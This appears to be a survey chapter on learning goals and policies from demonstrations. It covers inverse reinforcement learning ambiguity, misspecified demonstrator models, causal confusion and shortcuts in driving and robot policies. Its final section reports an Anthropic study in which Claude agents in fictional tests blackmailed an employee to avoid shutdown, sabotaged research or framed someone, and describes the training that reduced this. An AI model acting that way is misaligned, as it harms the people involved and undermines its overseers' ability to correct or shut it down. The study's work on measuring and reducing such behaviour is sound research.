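The ambiguity in the bookkeeper's case matters because the goals of clearing the inbox and respecting the spending rules rank policies differently once the roofing invoice arrives. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that if people choose in a particular noisy way, demonstrations of people pursuing the same reward in sufficiently different environments resolve the ambiguity.

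### The noisily rational model

The simple model of a noisy demonstrator given earlier considers only the reward for the action itself. The more common version, called the noisily rational or Boltzmann model, also counts later rewards. In this version a person in state $s$ picks action $a$ with probability

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the person can expect after taking that action and acting optimally from then on. The number $\beta$ sets how consistently people choose what is best for them. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random. If one of two options is better by 4 points, they pick it 60% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ and 98% of the time at $\beta = 1$. (The simple model divided by $\beta$ instead of multiplying, so there a larger $\beta$ meant a more erratic person.)

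Under this model, the all-zero reward no longer fits all behaviour, because it predicts random choices and most people are more consistent. The model also gives every action a probability, so a learner can apply Bayes' rule. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) used the rule to combine prior knowledge with an expert's actions, which gave a probability for each possible reward instead of a single best guess.

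Suppose a learner watches a woman walk from the station to her office. She takes a 10-minute path around a lawn, although a path across it takes 6 minutes. The learner considers two possible goals. She may only want to save time, in which case she loses 1 point per minute, or she may also want to protect the grass, in which case she loses another 8 points for crossing it.

| Possible goal | Value of long path | Value of short path | Chance of long path at $\beta = 1$ |
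|---|---|---|---|
| Save time | −10 | −6 | $1/(1+e^{4})$, or 1.8% |
| Save time and protect the lawn | −10 | −14 | $1/(1+e^{-4})$, or 98.2% |

If both goals seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that she wants to protect the lawn is now

$$\frac{0.982}{0.982 + 0.018} \approx 98\%.$$

In fact she doesn't care about the lawn. She wrongly believed that the short path was closed.

The arithmetic is correct, but the learner had no way to represent a false belief, so it attributed the detour to her goal. More data of the same kind makes the error worse. If she takes the long path again the next day, the probability rises to 99.97%. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 would reduce the probability after one walk to 60%, but it would also weaken the learner's correct inferences.

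Suppose instead that the learner also considers a third explanation, that she wants to save time but thinks the shorter path is closed, and gives all three the same prior probability. Then the lawn explanation ends up at 49% and the false-belief explanation at 50%. Both predict the long path almost perfectly, so the learner can't distinguish between them from this walk, and the result depends on their prior probabilities. To tell them apart, someone would have to tell her that the shorter path is open and watch what she does next.

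### Goals and irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that without further assumptions, a learner can't infer what a person wants by considering every way in which people go wrong and leaving the rest to the data. They describe a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into a policy $\pi = p(R)$. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and misconceptions. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward and the planner from it.

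Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Suppose the observer already knows the environment and what the person would do in every state. More watching then adds nothing.
2. Any reward is compatible with any policy. For every $R$ and $\pi$ there is a planner that ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$. Behaviour alone therefore excludes no reward.
3. Acting without knowing the reward is risky. Whatever policy the observer adopts, there is some reward under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half of the largest possible shortfall. (This step comes from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues.)
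4. The natural response is to prefer the simplest pair, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
5. Three absurd pairs come close to that minimum. One has a planner that ignores the reward, and a reward of zero. Another has a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward, and a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does. The last has a planner that always takes the lowest immediate reward, and a reward of −1 for whatever the person does.
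6. The pair we would call reasonable is probably more complex than these, because it has to specify human biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers can shift what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.
7. Even if a reasonable pair did turn out to be among the simplest, its opposite would be about as simple. Define a reversed planner by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then $(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$, so reversing both parts leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program.

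In the lawn example, the reversed pair is a woman who likes long walks, likes trampling grass even more, and reliably chooses what she wants least. An observer who can't rule out that she chooses badly can't use her behaviour to rule out this explanation. It isn't much more complicated than the normal one, though we'd call it silly.

Steps 2 and 7 follow from the definitions by simple mathematics. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that step 6 is a conjecture, and support it with evidence that people's judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and individuals, and even with the order of the questions. The steps about simplicity also depend on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the true pair has a one-character program. This doesn't seem to help much, because the designer would already need to know the true pair.

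The result shows only that behaviour and a preference for simplicity aren't enough together, and it doesn't establish how much else a learner needs. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation. The researchers call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set of them would allow a learner to infer the rest from data.

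Modest assumptions rule out the worst candidates. For example, assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the reversed pair. Researchers have also built models of particular biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead, and fitted them together with the person's preferences. Another approach is to start from the noisily rational model and adjust it to fit someone who makes systematic mistakes.

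The learner can also use other kinds of feedback. It could ask the walker why she went around, and the answer "I thought it was closed" would settle why. But her answer is also behaviour, so interpreting it requires assuming that people mostly tell the truth about their reasons. That assumption seems reasonable, though less so for habits that people can't explain.

### How much a wrong model distorts the reward

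Any such assumption will be somewhat wrong, so it matters how much error the inference can tolerate. Skalse and Abate study this for the standard models. They suppose that the person's true reward is $R^*$ and the person's behaviour is $g(R^*)$, while the learner assumes a different model $f$. With unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward $R_h$ that explains the behaviour under its own model:

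$$f(R_h) = g(R^*).$$

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls an assumed model of the demonstrator, $f$, robust to the true model, $g$, if the inferred reward $R_h$ is always close enough to the true reward $R^*$. "Close enough" can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The paper states exactly which errors each assumed model is robust to.

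- A learner that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates essentially no error under either standard. It has to find a reward that makes every slip look like the right choice.
- Under the weaker standard, the noisily rational model tolerates a good deal. The person has to take every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often, but the exact probabilities don't matter.
- Under the stricter standard, the noisily rational model tolerates only a wrong $\beta$. Doubling $\beta$ has the same effect on behaviour as doubling every reward, so a learner that assumes $\beta = 1$ for a person whose $\beta$ is 2 infers rewards that are twice too large but in the right proportions.
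- None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount rate or a wrong account of what actions lead to.

The last of these seems the most serious in practice. If the bookkeeper skips a two-minute check that would save her ten minutes next month, a learner that assumes she is patient has to infer that she dislikes checking. The walker planned as if the short path led nowhere, so a learner that assumes she knew the real paths will misinterpret her actions.

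These results only classify errors as tolerable or intolerable. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how large the errors are. To compare two rewards, they remove the differences that don't affect how policies are ranked, then rescale what remains. The resulting distance runs from 0, for rewards that rank all policies identically, to 1. Subtracting one list of rewards from the other would be misleading, because a reward and its double can be far apart although they rank policies identically, and two tiny rewards can be close together although they rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate conclude that a very mild error in the model of the demonstrator can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

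The lawn example shows how this can happen. Suppose the walker only wants to save time but is extremely erratic, with $\beta = 0.01$. She takes the short path 51% of the time, and a learner that knows her $\beta$ correctly infers that the short path is worth 4 points more to her. Now suppose that some quirk outside the model, such as following other pedestrians, lowers that share to 49%. The learner infers that the long path is worth 4 points more. A change of two percentage points has reversed the inferred goal, and for this one choice that is the largest possible error on Skalse and Abate's scale. A consistent walker is much safer to learn from. If she took the short path 96% of the time instead of 98%, a learner assuming $\beta = 1$ would infer an advantage of 3.2 points instead of 3.9.

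These theorems require a guarantee for every reward that the learner considers possible. A learner with good prior knowledge of what people want could do much better, and the framework allows for this by restricting the set of rewards. A wrong reward matters less if the aim is just to imitate someone in familiar situations, but it does matter for unfamiliar invoices, which inferring the bookkeeper's goal was supposed to help with.

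### When none of the learner's goals fits

A learner can be wrong about what a person wants if its list of possible goals doesn't include the right one. Bayes' rule by itself doesn't reveal this, because the listed goals' probabilities always add up to 1.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use $\beta$ as a warning signal. Engineers normally fix $\beta$ in advance, but here the learner estimates it together with the goal. High values of $\beta$ become more probable if some goal explains the demonstration well, and low values become more probable if the demonstration looks like random movement under every goal the learner tries. At $\beta = 0$ every goal predicts the same thing, so the demonstration doesn't change the learner's prior beliefs. A robot could also stop and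 ask for clarification when $\beta$ is low.

They tested this with 12 people, who guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, past a laptop. The learner could represent three concerns: moving efficiently, staying close to the table and staying away from the laptop. It considered 19 combinations of these, each with nine values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100.

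When the participants had to protect the laptop, the learner inferred the right goal with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. The other two came too close to the laptop. With all 12 combined, the learner still inferred the right goal, but the most probable $\beta$ was about 1, compared with 100 for the best single demonstration.

In another test, participants had to keep the coffee away from their own bodies, a goal the learner could not represent. The learner spread its probability over all the goals it could represent, at the lowest values of $\beta$. This is the desired result, because none of those goals was correct.

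The method did less well when participants started from a different position. The instruction was the same, but some people's paths happened to avoid the laptop too, and the learner inferred with high confidence from one of these paths that the person wanted to protect the laptop. When other people took a direct path past it, the learner's confidence stayed low. With all 12 combined, confidence was low overall, though protecting the laptop had a slight advantage.

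When asked to keep the cup close to the table, most people lowered it gradually. The robot's formula added up the cup's distance to the table at every point, so the ideal path went straight down and then along the surface. People had understood the instruction, but they interpreted "close to the table" differently from the engineers. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy, and the learner needed all 12 to identify the goal clearly.

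In another study, 12 people corrected the robot arm by pushing it while it moved. When they corrected something that the robot couldn't represent, the version that estimated $\beta$ ended up closer to the intended movement than one with a fixed $\beta$. When the robot could represent it, the two versions did about equally well, so the warning signal did little to worsen performance in these tasks.

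These are small studies of one kind of task with very few possible goals. A low $\beta$ also doesn't identify the problem. Bobu and colleagues point out that the right goal could be missing from the list, or the noisily rational model could describe the person poorly. A richer list makes detection harder because it is more likely to contain a wrong goal that fits. The lawn example has this problem even with two goals. Protecting the grass explains the detour very well, so a learner that estimated $\beta$ would be confident in the wrong goal.

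### When the person is wrong about the world

The walker's mistake matters in practice only if false beliefs change what people teach. Shaheen, West and Zhang, in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (2026), tested this in a randomised trial with 211 people, mostly university students. The participants, who all had the same goal, helped to plan routes for an elf who wanted to reach a cookie without falling into holes. Shaheen and colleagues told some participants that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery near the holes, then asked how likely the elf was to slip on a route along the edge.

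The participants then gave three kinds of feedback. They chose between two routes, dragged points on a planned route to correct it, and placed obstacles that stopped the elf and forced a new plan. They never saw the elf move, so they couldn't find out whether their belief was true. Shaheen and colleagues scored the feedback by how closely it matched the best routes for slippery ground rather than those for stable ground.

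The instructions changed people's beliefs, and those beliefs predicted their feedback. Shaheen and colleagues estimate that the instructions' effect on feedback through beliefs was about 0.59 standard deviations (95% interval 0.29 to 0.92) for participants who saw a grassy landscape and about 0.33 (0.15 to 0.55) for those who saw an icy one. They found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback.

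The evidence that the instructions changed the feedback is strong because the instructions were assigned at random. The evidence about beliefs is weaker because it depends on a statistical model and on one question about slipping. The instructions also had an effect that the answers to this question didn't account for. Some participants may have followed what sounded like a hint, although Shaheen and colleagues tried to avoid this by describing the ground without saying which route to take.

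The trial also didn't involve training a system on the feedback, so it doesn't show how wrong the inferred reward would have been. Participants did demonstrate routes themselves, but they did so before receiving the instructions, and the analysis used these demonstrations only as a baseline. People who avoid an edge when correcting a route probably also avoid it when demonstrating one, but this trial didn't test that.

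The results complicate the suggestion that other kinds of feedback can narrow the choice of goals. If the walker had to choose between the two paths on a map, she would still choose the long one, for the same wrong reason. The learner needs feedback about what she believes, or a model that includes her beliefs. Shaheen and colleagues cite work by Gong and Zhang that estimates a person's beliefs and reward together. That work also shows how a learner that ignores false beliefs can infer the opposite of what the person wants. Such methods still need some assumption about which beliefs are plausible, because Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to them too.

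Watching the system work might correct some of a user's false beliefs, but Shaheen and colleagues warn that a cautious user may never let it try the action that would disprove them. If a robot learns from the walker to go around the lawn, she won't see it take the short path and will have no reason to doubt that the path is closed.

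## Experiments on robots and simulated drivers trained by imitation

A policy can match its demonstrator almost perfectly on recorded situations and still respond to the wrong feature. Recordings of careful drivers show them braking for pedestrians, but they may also show a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the demonstrated action in the training data without being a reason for it. Held-out recordings can't expose the shortcut, because the light comes on with braking in those too. Experimenters have to create situations in which the light no longer goes with braking and see what the policy does.

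### Causal confusion

The brake light example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which describes two policies with the same network design and training drives. One is given images of the windscreen and dashboard, and the other is given the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's braking well, but only the policy with the covered dashboard can drive. The policy with the visible dashboard brakes only when the brake light is on, and because the light comes on only when the car brakes, the policy never starts braking.

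Extra information can make a policy worse because the recent past affects both what the camera shows now and what the driver does now. If the driver was braking for a pedestrian a moment ago, the brake light is on and the driver is probably still braking. Once the policy takes over, its own actions control the light, which then carries no information about pedestrians. A sound policy would predict what the driver would do if someone switched the light on or off by hand. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, predicting this correctly requires knowing which features influence the driver's actions.

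De Haan and colleagues tested imitation learning on MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, on a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and on three Atari games. For each task, they trained two policies on the same computer-generated demonstrations. One policy also received the demonstrator's previous action, which appeared in the Atari games as a small number on the screen. All the policies predicted held-out actions with almost no error, but those given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never did. In Pong, the policy that saw the number predicted actions more accurately but scored lower. Nothing else differed between the two policies, so this is strong evidence that the number caused the harm. However, the researchers had deliberately added a feature that they expected to cause trouble.

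Their remedy searches for the features that matter:

1. Train one network on the demonstrations while hiding a random subset of the features each time, and tell it which ones are hidden. With $n$ features, it can then act as any of $2^n$ policies, each using a different subset.
2. Try out some of these policies. Either let them run and record the total reward, or ask the expert what to do in the situations where they disagree most.
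3. Estimate how much each feature improves the result, and keep the policy that uses the best set. With 30 features there are over a billion subsets, so testing them all would be impossible.

Both versions identified the true causes on MountainCar and Hopper. Running the policies closed most of the gap within tens of trials. Asking the expert closed part of it and took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds for MountainCar and tens of thousands for Hopper to reach similar scores. Running the policies also helped on all three Atari games, but asking the expert didn't work there. De Haan and colleagues suspect that agreeing with an expert is an imperfect substitute for playing well.

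The method's trial runs need a score, but demonstrations are most useful when nobody can define one. The method also needs separate features to hide. Pictures don't come divided into features, so de Haan and colleagues had another network compress each Atari picture into 30 or 50 numbers. When they deliberately mixed MountainCar's features, the score after expert queries fell from −140 to −165.

### The copycat problem

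A policy given information about its last action can learn to repeat it. Suppose a camera takes ten pictures a second and a driver brakes for two seconds out of every twenty. The rule "repeat the last action" is then wrong on only 2 of every 200 pictures, when the braking starts and when it stops. The rule is 99% accurate, but a car following it would never start or stop braking. Researchers call this the copycat problem. A related failure is the "inertia problem", in which a car that has stopped tends to stay stopped. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) proposes a causal learning method to address it.

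A policy can work out the previous action from the car's recent positions, even if the action doesn't appear on the screen. De Haan and colleagues reproduce a test by Wang and colleagues in the video game GTA V. A policy with access to the car's past path predicted the expert's actions better than one without it, but drove about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. The collision counts varied a lot, so the exact ratio is unreliable.

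Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, argue that the usual tests miss this failure because they use the original recordings, where a car's last second of driving largely determines what it does next. Their benchmark keeps that second but changes the destination. Software searches the map for places about as far away as the original destination that the car could have reached by turning, going straight or changing lane. This turned 3,888 real traffic scenes into 9,096.

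An imitation-trained planner called MTR then drove through the scenes in a simulator, where its actions affected what happened next. The other cars followed fixed rules. A run counted as complete if the car came within 2 metres of its destination.

| Destinations and planner | Completed | Collided | Left the road | Got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, imitation only | 51% | 12% | 4% | 33% |
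| New, imitation only | 21% | 14% | 4% | 61% |
| New, imitation only, taking the predicted path nearest the destination | 31% | 16% | 9% | 45% |
| New, imitation plus reinforcement learning | 50% | 22% | 27% | 1% |

The fall from 51% to 21% is a poor measure of copying, because MTR normally takes the most probable of its six predicted paths without being given the destination. Taking the path nearest the destination, which gives 31%, is fairer. Some of the new destinations may still be hard for anyone to reach at the car's speed, and there was no human driver for comparison. Zhou, Shi and Li also didn't test a version of the planner without the last second of motion. Their results show that this planner performs poorly on new destinations, but copying its own motion is only one possible reason.

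Adding reinforcement learning, in which the planner learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties, brought completion back to 50%. Zhou, Shi and Li describe the combined planner as safer, which seems wrong, because almost half of its runs ended in a collision or off the road. The best imitation-only version did so in a quarter of its runs, and although it got stuck more often, a passenger would probably prefer it.

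### Shortcuts from pooled robot data

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers often train them on recordings pooled from many laboratories. The best-known pool, Open X-Embodiment, contains over a million episodes. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, found that scenes and instructions vary little within each laboratory's collection, and that the collections hardly overlap in appearance. When they told three policies trained on the pool to put a spoon on a towel, all three reached for a Coke can. The two tasks came from different collections, so the policies had apparently associated the scene with a task and ignored the instruction.

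Some simple mathematics shows how this can happen. Suppose two collections of equal size share no camera viewpoints and no tasks. Within each collection, viewpoint and task are independent. In the pool they aren't, because the viewpoint reveals the collection and the collection narrows down the task. Xing and colleagues measure the connection between task $u$ and viewpoint $v$ on a scale from 0 to 1:

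$$\frac{2I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)} = \frac{4}{C+4}.$$

Here $H$ is entropy, or variety in bits, $I$ is the information that task and viewpoint share, and $C$ is the sum of the entropies of task and viewpoint within both collections. If each collection has one viewpoint and one task, $C$ is 0 and the measure is 1, so the policy never needs the instruction. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in each, $C$ is 8 and the measure drops to 1/3. The viewpoint still reveals the collection, but the policy needs the instruction to choose among that collection's four tasks.

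Overlap also helps, since a viewpoint that occurs in both collections no longer reveals which one an example came from. Xing and colleagues give an upper bound that falls to zero when the two collections contain all the same viewpoints and tasks. This seems to also assume that the shared items are about equally common in both, because a viewpoint that makes up 99% of one collection and 1% of the other would still be a strong clue.

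The experiments tested the idea with three policies on LIBERO, a widely used set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. In training, each of two ranges of viewpoints always appeared with its own set of object positions. In testing, the pairings were swapped. More variety within each set of recordings and a smaller gap between the two generally weakened the shortcut, and some policies that had failed every trial then succeeded in some. But more object positions didn't help a policy that received no instructions, probably because the pictures alone didn't show which object mattered.

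More variety isn't always better. Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, so the viewpoint alone identified the task. For the policy they tested, success on swapped pairings of task and viewpoint fell to zero.

The last test used a real robot arm, two cameras and a large pretrained policy called π0. In the extra training, the researchers paired each camera view with one object. When they swapped the views, π0 followed the instruction only 20% of the time. Adding demonstrations of a third object from both views raised this to 75%. That gain could partly come from having more data, but success also rose to 55% when software redrew the existing pictures from the other camera's position, which added no new demonstrations. Breaking the link between view and object therefore helped. Xing and colleagues could identify the shortcuts in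 these experiments because they had put them there, but they acknowledge that they haven't found out which shortcuts policies use after training on the full pool.

### Changing the scene after training

A good score on LIBERO's standard test is weak evidence that a policy hasn't learned shortcuts. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects moved by barely visible amounts, so a policy that has memorised its movements can score above 90%. Their version changes the objects' appearance or positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the background. They used it to test π0, its successor π0.5 and another public model, OpenVLA.

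LIBERO-Plus, a separate extension, covers more physical disturbances. *APT* (2026) lists seven: object layout, camera viewpoint, the robot's starting position, wording, lighting, background textures and sensor noise. The change in wording can be as small as replacing "pick up" with "grasp", an example from *Libra-VLA* (2026).

Other teams have since used LIBERO-PRO. *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) gives a before-and-after comparison for π0, and *RageVLA* (2026) cites an independent re-run of π0.5.

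| What changed | Model | Success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | π0 | 88.5% | *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* |
| Average over five kinds of change | π0 | 36.0% | *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* |
| Positions, in one group of tasks | OpenVLA and π0 | 0% | Zhou, Xu and colleagues |
| Positions, in the same group | π0.5 | 38% | Zhou, Xu and colleagues |
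| Wording of the instruction | π0.5 | 96% | *RageVLA* |
| Task, such as which object to pick up | π0.5 | 4% or 26% | *RageVLA* |

Drops of this size aren't due to chance. Zhou, Xu and colleagues ran each task 50 times. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) follows the benchmark's official protocol and uses 200 runs for each type of change in each group of ten tasks.

The 96% for new wording does not show that a policy follows its instructions, because one that ignores them would also do well on that test. In an example from Zhou, Xu and colleagues, a policy told to put the salad dressing in a basket made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters. It also picked up a tin of alphabet soup that had replaced the dressing, and closed its gripper on air when the dressing was gone.

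It isn't obvious what the policy should have done when the dressing was removed, since no demonstration showed a robot declining a task. The failures with moved objects are more informative. Reaching for the bottle and reaching for a particular spot led to practically the same movement in the demonstrations, so they fit either rule, much as several rules fit the bookkeeper's five invoices. These models' broad earlier training was evidently not enough to make them prefer the bottle.

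*RageVLA* notes that LIBERO-PRO's release contains two different position tests. In one, two to four objects swap places, and in the other, only the object to be picked up moves. "Position" scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable. The two figures for changed tasks depend on whether the test software takes the instruction from a file's name or the task's definition, so the software may cause some of the apparent failure.

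These tests also leave out the user. The researchers decide what to change and reset the scene after every run. Someone living with such a robot might learn to leave the bottle where the robot can find it, which would hide the shortcut. Or they might see the robot grasp at nothing and stop using it. Months of use could also reveal shortcuts that nobody thought to test for, which is partly why Xing and colleagues call for long deployments.

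### Why robots do better when they look less often

Many robot policies carry out several actions before they use the cameras again. The theory of action chunking described earlier explains this as a way to keep small errors from growing. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, think the main reason is the policies' poor memory. Most of these policies see only the last one or two camera frames, while a person giving a demonstration remembers what they were doing.

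Suppose a person pauses for ten frames to line up a part. A policy whose input is two identical frames can't determine how long the pause has lasted. If it copies the frequencies in the recordings, it has about a one in ten chance of moving on at each frame, and about a 4% chance of still waiting after 30 frames. If it always takes the most common action, it never moves on. A policy that commits to ten actions at a time chooses between waiting and moving on less often.

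To test this, Zeng and colleagues changed the demonstrator and kept everything else the same. The task was to screw a leg onto a table top in simulation, with 200 demonstrations from each of three sources:

- With a person's demonstrations, the policy did best when it carried out a moderate number of actions between looks.
- With demonstrations from a script that used only what the policy could see, it did best when it looked after every action.
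- When the researchers added human-like pauses, hidden plans and repeated attempts at alignment to the script, a moderate number became best again.

The same difference between human and automated demonstrators appeared in three other tasks. The third source is the most convincing because it shows that these habits are enough to produce the effect.

They then tested the rival explanation with a version of DAgger on the table-leg task. The policy ran, and for each failure a person marked the moment to step in. The simulator went back to that moment, and the scripted expert finished the task from there. Each of three rounds added 40 corrections to the training data. If looking less often mainly limits the growth of errors, it should have helped less after the corrections were added. It helped slightly less with the plain script, but its effect did not change noticeably with the human-like script.

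Growing errors still mattered when data were scarce. With 100 demonstrations from the plain script, the policy did best when it took four actions between observations, but this advantage disappeared with 200 or more demonstrations. That may explain part of the disagreement with Zhang and colleagues, who found that chunking helped even when the policy observed everything. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the earlier experiment used too little data, or that its expert distorted the results because it succeeded only about 70% of the time and only its successes went into training. They haven't shown that either is the cause, and their correction test covers a single simulated task. Memory looks like the bigger factor for policies trained on a few hundred human demonstrations, but it probably isn't the only one.

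If memory is the problem, giving the policy more frames should help. In one experiment, a real two-armed robot had to tip exactly one pill out of a bottle. With two frames of memory, the policy succeeded 50% of the time when it took two actions between observations and 75% when it took eight. With eight frames, it succeeded 90% of the time when it took two actions and 60% when it took eight. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the advantage of 90% over 75% could be luck. But four simulated tasks and a second real one, sliding a paper slip into a small bag, showed the same general pattern.

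This seems to conflict with the driving experiments, where access to the past made policies worse. Zeng and colleagues point to larger datasets and better networks as reasons for the difference, and some of their networks have a safeguard against relying only on the latest frames. Another reason may be that the past sometimes really does cause what the demonstrator does. A person halfway through turning a screw keeps turning because of what they have just done, whereas a driver should brake for a pedestrian whether or not the car was already braking.

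### Demonstrations that include mistakes

A demonstrator who never makes mistakes, like the expert in the Mario experiment, gives a policy no examples of how to recover. The correction rounds in the table-leg experiment supplied such examples, because each correction began where the policy was failing. Zeng and colleagues report that these rounds mainly fixed basic errors such as missed insertions. For a task with gears, they added a little random noise to the scripted expert from the start, because perfect insertions would have shown the policy too narrow a range of situations. They didn't test that choice separately, but it fits the experiments described earlier in which noisy demonstrations made policies more robust.

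Policies trained on flawed demonstrations can learn the flaws. The human-like script sometimes lined up the table leg several times before picking it up, and policies trained on it would hover and repeat the alignment without ever grasping the leg. Three rounds of corrections didn't fix this, perhaps because the corrections contained the same habit. Behaviour cloning doesn't distinguish a slip from the action that repairs it. Adding random noise during demonstrations avoids this problem if the software records only the demonstrator's own commands.

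Collecting such examples is easy in a simulator, which can return to any earlier moment. Gao and colleagues point out that a failure on a real robot may damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue its original plan. Likewise, the bookkeeper is unlikely to send €12,000 to the wrong contractor just to show her agent how to get it back.

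## Experiments on language models trained or steered with demonstrations

Developers can often show a language model a dangerous situation without causing real damage, because the situation is only text. They can write a story in which an AI agent has the chance to do harm, add a response in which the agent behaves well, and train the model on the pair. They still have to test how the model behaves in situations they didn't write.

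### Refusals with and without reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic addressed misbehaviour in its Claude models. In one fictional test, a model working as a company's agent learns from emails that an employee who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed him. Two other tests gave the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across the three tests.

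The researchers began by demonstrating the right behaviour in very similar situations. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI agent has a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it. A language model judge removed any transcript in which the agent took the unethical option. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts reduced misbehaviour only to 15%.

The researchers then added a passage to Claude's instructions while it wrote the responses. One such passage told it to admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They deleted the passage before training, so the model learned to respond this way without it. The agent declined the unethical option in both the old and new responses, but in the new ones it more often discussed its values instead of just ignoring the option. With the best passage, misbehaviour fell to about 3%.

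Another dataset was quite different from the tests. In it, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model advised the user on what to do. The model had no tools and faced no dilemma of its own.

| What the added demonstrations showed | Amount of text | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | None | 22% |
| An agent declining the unethical option | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
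| An agent declining and reasoning about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, in a larger set | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| A model advising a user on the user's dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice data did as well as a dataset 28 times larger that the researchers had built to resemble the tests. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misbehaviour on a separate automated audit that covers a wider range of situations.

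Good results on the tests can be misleading. Anthropic trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on scenarios that resembled the tests, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic did not train on those scenarios. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

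Kutasov and colleagues think the fault arose because Claude's earlier safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, which gave little guidance to an agent with access to company email. They think the model fell back on the text it had first learned from, treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acting as AIs in science fiction often do. Consistent with this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on invented stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, although the stories weren't aimed at blackmail or the other tests. In one experiment, training on a larger set of stories and documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

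They attribute the advantage of the better responses to principles generalising further than actions, which is plausible. A transcript in which an agent doesn't use an email for blackmail fits many rules, including "never mention affairs", and an explanation of why blackmail is wrong rules out some of these.

However, the experiments don't isolate the effect of reasons, because the extra passages also changed what the agent did. In one published example, the agent plans to state its objections openly and raise them through the proper channels. A similar doubt applies to the advice data. Claude wrote each answer under instructions to follow the constitution, then compared it with the relevant part and rewrote it. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The first answers presumably gave reasons too, so giving reasons can't be enough.

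The researchers reduced misbehaviour further with a technique that involved no reasons. During training, they preceded well-behaved responses with a passage telling the model to stop at nothing. This may have worked because it strengthened the temptation in the demonstrations.

Anthropic was also testing its own models, and it wrote the training data and designed both the tests and the audit. Its researchers tried many versions of the datasets, so some of the improvement may come from selecting versions that happened to suit the tests. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere, that they mostly used smaller Claude models, and that other developers may get different results.

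### Testing the explanation on small models

If stating the reason for a behaviour helps it spread, the effect should also appear outside Anthropic. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested this on small public models in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, starting with a trivial habit. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on worked solutions to maths problems, each with the final answer in a box. They wanted the model to box all its final answers, including gift suggestions and technical instructions.

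After training on the examples alone, the model boxed 10.3% of its answers to questions outside maths. This low rate is reasonable, since all the boxed answers in the examples were in maths. The researchers then began every training response with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer, and the rate rose to 94.5%.

The sentence states a rule without giving a reason for it, and de la Fuente and Conmy call it a deliberately weak analogue of Anthropic's explanations. It seems to work because the model learns to write the sentence and then continues consistently with it. In one check, the training loss excluded the boxed answers, so the model was not directly trained to produce them, but it still boxed 97.4% of answers outside maths.

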